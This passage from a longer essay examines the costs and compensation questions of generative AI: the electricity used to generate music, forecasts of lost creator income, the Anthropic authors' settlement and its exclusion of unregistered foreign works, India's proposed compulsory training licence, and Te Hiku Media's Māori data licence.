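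Streaming an existing track takes much less electricity than generating a new one. A three-minute file at high quality is about 7 MB. If networks and data centres use 0.02 kWh per gigabyte and a phone with earphones draws 1 watt, one play takes about 0.2 Wh. Generating a song at 15 Wh therefore uses about as much electricity as playing it 75 times. A million plays would take 200 kWh, making the 15 Wh negligible, but generation accounts for almost all the energy used by a song that nobody plays.

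Generating the 90,000 AI tracks that Deezer receives each day would take about 490 MWh a year at that rate. This is wasteful, since hardly anyone hears them, but it is less than half the electricity estimated earlier for one day of ChatGPT prompts. People also generate many songs that they never upload. Strzelecki estimates that if each of Suno's 25 million users made one two-minute piece a week, they would use almost 13 GWh a year, which is as much as the world's data centres use in a quarter of an hour.

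Holzapfel's network would be a different matter, because every play would need a new track. Suppose 500 million people listened for an hour a day:

| | Electricity per three-minute track | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming stored tracks | 0.2 Wh | 0.7 TWh |
| Generating each track, least demanding model at 25 steps | 1 Wh | 3.7 TWh |
| Generating each track, most demanding model at 100 steps | 18 Wh | 66 TWh |

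The highest figure equals about 14% of the electricity data centres used in 2025. The thought experiment therefore raises a serious environmental worry, but one that depends heavily on the model and its settings.

Cost may be why no platform has rushed to do this. At 8 cents per kWh, with electricity making up 7% of the cost of computing, the same energy figures imply that an hour of generated music would cost between about 2 and 40 cents. Royalties for an hour of music, at half a cent per track, come to about 10 cents. A platform that wants to avoid royalties would do better to generate one track and play it to a million people. This would use very little energy, greatly reducing the environmental harm in Holzapfel's scenario, but the social harm to musicians would be the same.

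In *Wasteful Computation*, Holopainen proposes that artists write their own simple programs. This would save energy and is closer to what Attali meant by composition. But it appeals mainly to people who enjoy programming, and it wouldn't help a songwriter whose royalties are falling.

### The CISAC forecast

The best-known forecast of lost income comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, which collect royalties for songwriters, screenwriters and other creators. The study, published in December 2024, estimates that 24% of music creators' income and 21% of audiovisual creators' income will be at risk by 2028. It puts the cumulative loss over five years at €22 billion, including €10 billion in music.

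The consultants combined industry interviews with a market model. They counted losses from AI products replacing human work and from developers using that work without payment, and they assumed the law would not change. CISAC campaigns for laws that would make developers pay, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Deezer, which took part in the study, cites the study in its announcements.

The consultants measured the 24% loss against what creators would otherwise have earned in 2028. Wendel gives the annual loss in music as up to €4 billion, which implies an income of almost €17 billion without AI. CISAC's members collected about €12.6 billion for music in 2024. So even if the forecast came true, creators would lose four years of growth but still earn roughly as much in 2028 as they did in 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

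The forecast also predicts that AI music will take about 20% of streaming platforms' revenue by 2028, and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell background music for films and advertisements. AI music accounts for only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, and most of those are fraudulent. That share would have to grow roughly sevenfold or more in two years to reach 20%, so the streaming forecast looks too high, at least for services that don't recommend AI music. The 60% forecast is easier to believe, because an advertiser who needs thirty seconds of background guitar doesn't care who plays it. Deezer's figures don't cover that market.

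### Musicians in poorer countries

The CISAC forecast mainly covers people who already earn royalties. CISAC's African member societies collect less than 1% of its total, so a global percentage is a poor guide to the prospects of a musician in Antananarivo who earns a living playing weddings and concerts. AI can't easily replace that work. A composer in Nairobi who sells background music to foreign clients online is much more exposed, and so is any session guitarist whom a singer would have hired before AI could generate the part.

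The singer herself may gain, because a basic paid plan from Suno costs about $10 a month. That is more than a fifth of average income in Madagascar, but probably much less than hiring a studio and a band. In many places AI could therefore move income from instrumentalists to singers and songwriters within the same country. In the Ipsos survey, 61% of Brazilians thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. Brazil had the highest share and was the only middle-income country surveyed. But most of those people are listeners, who don't have to compete with AI.

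The platforms' defences against spam can also hurt small musicians. Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year. This makes it less profitable to commit fraud with thousands of obscure tracks, but a singer in a language with few speakers may also fall below the threshold. Deezer's plan to delete tracks that nobody has played for months could hurt small musicians too, unless it exempts music made by people.

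Generative models are bad at traditional styles of music, which gives the musicians who play them some protection. Strzelecki suggests asking a generator for part of a particular raga, played on a bamboo flute in the manner of one North Indian school. He expects it to fail, because models learn what is typical of their training data and such music is rare there. This weakness also makes the tools less useful to those musicians. A developer could correct it by collecting more recordings, but Holzapfel, Jääskeläinen and Kaila warn that this can be neocolonial even when the music is legally free to use, because the communities that made it often have little say. A flautist who plays such music might reasonably prefer that the models stay bad at it.

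## Paying for training data: the Anthropic book settlement and India's licence proposal

The record companies that licensed their catalogues to Udio and Suno could bargain because they owned huge numbers of recordings and could afford to sue. Few individual authors have either advantage. They can sue as a group, as authors did against the AI company Anthropic in the United States. A government can let developers train on everything and charge them a royalty, as an official committee in India has proposed. Or a community can keep its data and decide who may use it, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media does in New Zealand.

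### What Anthropic is paying for

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI on copyrighted books wasn't illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites (AP, 2026). He treated training as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. In his view, authors had no more reason to complain about it than about schoolchildren learning to write well and later producing competing books. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought.

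The settlement therefore concerns only books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) calls the people it covers the "LibGen & PiLiMi Pirated Books Class". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic has stated that it didn't use any part of either collection to train a model it released commercially. News reports nevertheless often describe the money as payment for training Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

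If Anthropic had bought a $20 copy of each of the 482,460 books on the settlement's list, it would have spent less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. Under Alsup's ruling, it would then have owed the authors nothing for training on them. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to avoid pirate sites, but very little reason to pay for a licence.

Authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They kept any claims about what its models produce and about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but can keep its models.

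### How much each book earns

Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each listed book. In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement and awarded the authors' lawyers $101.6 million, about a third of what they had first requested. Another $20.9 million covers expenses, a reserve for administration and small awards to the named plaintiffs. That leaves about $2,855 per listed book. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the books by April, and if all the remaining money goes to them, they will receive about $3,130 per book.

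Authors often have to share this payment with a publisher. The claims process assumes an equal split unless someone shows that a contract requires a different one, according to Kostick, in *Irish Writers and the Anthropic Settlement*. An equal split would give the author roughly $1,560.

Bishop (2026) argued in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* that many authors' contracts entitle them to the whole sum. Bishop is a professor of copyright law and believes the settlement wrongly left out four of her books. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection and found no sign of collusion behind the settlement, but her order doesn't show how many of the claims came from authors and how many from publishers. The number of claimed books rose by about 176,000 between 19 March and 16 April, which suggests publishers were filing in bulk before the deadline.

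The administrators planned to send first payments of about 70% of each award in the last week of November 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing that month made the remaining $450 million due within 30 days.

### Why registration mattered

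To be on the list, a book needed a standard book number or an Amazon one. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office:

- within five years of publication, and
- before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication.

In most countries, including the United States, authors get copyright automatically when they write something. But under US law, owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work in time. These damages are set by law, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Without them, an owner has to prove an actual loss or show what the copier gained.

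For example, suppose Anthropic downloaded two novels that each sell for $15 as e-books, and only one author registered her book in time. She can ask for at least $750 without proving any loss. The other author might be able to prove only one lost sale. No lawyer would take his case for a share of $15, and even 100,000 similar cases would add up to only $1.5 million.

Although the registration requirement excluded many foreign authors, the register helped the lawyers to identify the books and their owners, which made it much easier to pay anyone. Australia has no such register, and *Why are there no copyright class actions* (Chan, 2026) gives this as one reason why nobody has ever brought an equivalent case there.

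### How many foreign authors missed out

The best evidence is a count of books by language rather than of authors by country. Anthropic downloaded about 7 million files, many of them duplicates, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*. According to the official notice that Bishop quotes, the files included about 4 million unique works, of which around 2.5 million were in languages other than English, and most of those 2.5 million were unregistered.

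The settlement covers only about 12% of the 4 million works. Whatever languages the listed books are in, it left out at least roughly 2 million foreign-language works and a million English ones. The exclusion was therefore very large, but these figures don't give the number of foreign authors excluded, because some of the works must be old enough to be out of copyright and a German translation of an American novel counts as a foreign-language work.

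The New Zealand Society of Authors had records of about 3,500 local titles in the pirated data, but expected only dozens of local authors to qualify for the settlement, according to RNZ's *NZ authors among global payout* (2025). Kostick, an Irish novelist, has 37 works in LibGen and can claim for three. According to the European Writers' Council's *EWC stays cautious on the Anthropic settlement proposal for U.S. copyright claims* (2025), the only European writers on the list are a few who had been translated.

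These local counts may be too high because many authors checked a LibGen database that The Atlantic published in 2025, whereas Anthropic downloaded its books in 2021 and 2022, as the Authors Guild points out. But even if Anthropic took only half of Kostick's 37 works, he can claim for just a small share of them.

The authors' lawyers replied, in the *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), that anyone, including foreign publishers and people who don't write in English, can register a book in the United States. That is true, but books registered after the downloads didn't qualify. Few authors in Dhaka or Dublin had a reason to register earlier. The US Copyright Office charges $45 to $65 for most online applications, which is at least a month's average income in Madagascar. Registration pays off only if someone in the United States copies the book and then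 loses or settles a lawsuit.

Eight Italian publishers also objected. Martínez-Olguín held that people outside the settlement have no standing to object to it, and that they lose nothing because they can still sue. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that separate lawsuits had already begun. But the right to sue is worth little to an author with an unregistered book, who can't get statutory damages. Bishop argues that Congress freed foreign authors from the registration requirement. She is right that they can sue without registering, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that they must still register to get statutory damages.

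Some foreign authors were on the list but heard about the settlement late. A writer named Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, learned of it from a friend one day after the deadline for opting out. She said she had received no Spanish translation of the notice. The judge let her withdraw and keep her right to sue.

### India's compulsory licence

Under India's proposal, authors wouldn't need to sue or register in another country. In December 2025 a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, the ministry department in charge of copyright, published a working paper that recommends a single licence for AI training. It would work like this:

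1. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, without asking. Owners couldn't refuse.
2. A developer would pay nothing until it made money from the model. It would then pay a percentage of the global revenue from its AI systems. A committee appointed by the government would set the rate.
3. A new non-profit organisation, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money.
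4. The collective would pass it to organisations that represent each type of work, such as music or books. They would pay the creators, including non-members who had registered their works for royalties.

The working paper sets no rate, so any estimate of payments depends on assumptions. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year worldwide and the rate is 1%. It pays $100 million. If administration takes 10% and written works get 40% of the rest, writers and publishers have $36 million to share. With equal shares, the payment depends on how many works people register:

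| Registered written works | Payment per work per year |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $36 |
| 10 million | $3.60 |
| 50 million | $0.72 |

If 1 million works shared the royalty, a book would need more than 80 years to earn what it gets from the Anthropic settlement, or about nine years if ten developers of the same size paid. The comparison is not entirely fair to India's plan, since Anthropic was settling a piracy claim and the royalty would be an annual payment for lawful use. But it shows how little each work receives when millions share a small percentage.

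Equal shares would also reward people who register thousands of machine-written books, much as streaming fraud rewards people who upload thousands of fake tracks. Paying by use would be fairer, but the collective would need to know which works each developer trained on and how much it used each one. Developers have this information but rarely publish it.

Charging a share of global revenue would also be a problem if many countries did it. If 20 countries each charged 1%, a developer would owe 20% of its worldwide revenue, even if it earned very little in most of those countries. A charge on sales in India would avoid this but raise much less. Copyright treaties generally require India to treat foreign authors as it treats its own, so large American and British publishers could claim part of the money.

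### Objections from industry and creators

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, took part in the committee and dissented. It compares a compulsory royalty to a tax on innovation. It would prefer a legal exception for text and data mining (the automated copying of works to find patterns in them) that lets copyright owners opt out.

For a small company, the royalty would still be much cheaper than buying licences one by one. The European Writers' Council cites a deal in which Microsoft licensed non-fiction from HarperCollins at $5,000 a book for three years. At that price, 100,000 books would cost $500 million. An Indian start-up with $1 million in revenue could not pay this, but at a 1% rate it would owe $10,000 a year and could train on everything it could lawfully get. An exception that required no payment would cost Nasscom's members even less.

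Creators object instead that the licence takes away their right to refuse. Three months before the Indian proposal, the European Writers' Council insisted that any future law should include only voluntary transfers of rights. It says over half of Europe's 1.2 million active authors don't want their books used in AI training. That figure comes from a survey of the Council's own members, whose organisations represent 250,000 writers and translators, so it may not hold for the rest. But many creators clearly object on principle, as did almost all the visual artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, and a royalty of a few dollars wouldn't change their minds.

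Nasscom's plan would give creators more control than the committee's because they could opt out, but those who stayed in would get no money. Authors who mainly want income should therefore prefer the committee's plan. Nasscom's is better for those who mainly want to keep their work out of AI training, provided that developers respect the opt-out.

A third group could lose under either plan. Folk musicians, craftspeople and writers who publish informally often belong to no royalty organisation and may not know that they have to register. Money that their work helped to earn could then go to creators who registered. The committee tried to address this by including non-members, but its success would depend on how well the collective reached people in dozens of languages.

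The department took public comments into early 2026. The working paper has no legal force, and India's Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act of 1957 to create the licence.

### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand with decades of recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked speakers to read sentences aloud for a speech recogniser. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days.

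Te Hiku shares its data under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence treats the station as the guardian of the data rather than its owner. Anyone who uses the data must get permission, respect Māori values and the speakers' consent, and pass benefits back to Māori. An open licence would let anyone use the recordings on equal terms. Te Hiku argues that this isn't equal in practice, because large technology companies have the money and computers to profit from open data and most Māori communities don't.

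Te Hiku, a Māori station, has refused offers for its audio. Lionbridge, an American company that supplied language data to technology firms, proposed to pay about $45 an hour, or $13,500 for 300 hours, which is a little over $5 for each person who took part. Te Hiku turned it down and built its own speech recogniser, so that Māori wouldn't have to buy back services made from their own voices.

A licence only binds people who get the data from Te Hiku, so OpenAI didn't need Te Hiku's permission to train Whisper, a competing speech recogniser released in 2022, on audio from the internet. OpenAI listed 1,381 hours of that audio as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its campaign. The total may be too high, since OpenAI admitted that its software had mislabelled a lot of English audio as Welsh.

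It is also unclear who should speak for a language. A Māori student in Auckland might want every chatbot to understand her as soon as possible, while an elder who recorded his voice for the station might want no foreign company to have it. Te Hiku has a good claim to decide how to use recordings that people gave it for a stated purpose, but a weaker claim to decide about everything anyone says in te reo Māori.

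### Does unpaid training repeat colonialism?

Te Hiku's leaders describe the taking of language data as a new form of colonisation. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make a general version of this argument under the name "data colonialism". Colonial powers treated inhabited land as empty and free to claim, and technology companies similarly treat text, pictures and speech online as raw material that is free to take. The companies process it in rich countries and sell the product back to the people it came from. Couldry and Mejias argue that this serves the same purpose as historical colonialism, taking resources from people for profit, but they don't claim that it is as violent.

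The settlement offers some support. Anthropic took books in many languages, but the compensation went mainly to owners who had registered them in the United States. This happened because of an old rule about damages, not a decision to pay foreigners less, but the result for a Bengali novelist is the same. Most of the excluded authors got nothing, while data workers in Madagascar are at least paid something for helping to train models.

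Trade in culture is unequal too. According to UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026), world trade in cultural goods reached $254 billion in 2023, and developing countries supplied 46% of the exports. But they accounted for just over 20% of trade in cultural services, which include the licensing and streaming of films and music. Payments for AI training would resemble trade in services. If developers paid for training data in the same proportions, about a fifth of the money would go to countries with more than four fifths of the world's people. The 46% is also an unreliable guide to the position of most poor countries, because UNESCO counts China, a very large exporter, as a developing country.

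The comparison with colonialism has weaknesses. Training a model on a poem doesn't use up the poem, as mining uses up ore. People have always learned from other people's writing without paying, and Alsup applied the same reasoning to models. Users in poorer countries also benefit from the models, including the subtitler in Dhaka who works faster with a translation model.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court criticised the comparison with schoolchildren, on the grounds that a child who learns from a novelist can't produce a million competing books in a week. He ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had brought too little evidence, but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. If he is right, the important question is whether models reduce what authors earn. They could do so in any country, and this argument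 doesn't depend on a theory of colonialism.

The theory is more useful for explaining why the same rule can affect people differently. Requiring a licence for everything would mainly help owners of large catalogues, since a developer can sign one contract with HarperCollins more easily than 10,000 contracts with Kenyan authors. It would also protect the largest developers from smaller competitors that couldn't afford the licences.

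Per-book fees could also hurt speakers of smaller languages. If each book cost the same to license, a developer would start with English, where each book serves the most customers, and might leave out Yoruba or Tamasheq altogether. Its models would then become even worse in languages they already handle badly. India's proposed blanket licence would avoid this problem because adding another Bengali book would cost the developer nothing extra.

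Te Hiku shows that refusing outside companies doesn't have to leave a language without good tools. But New Zealand's government awarded the station and its partners NZ$13 million for their language technology. A radio station in Mali that turned down a foreign developer probably wouldn't find that much money at home, so it might do better to accept if the developer gives it a free copy of the model and the right to improve it.
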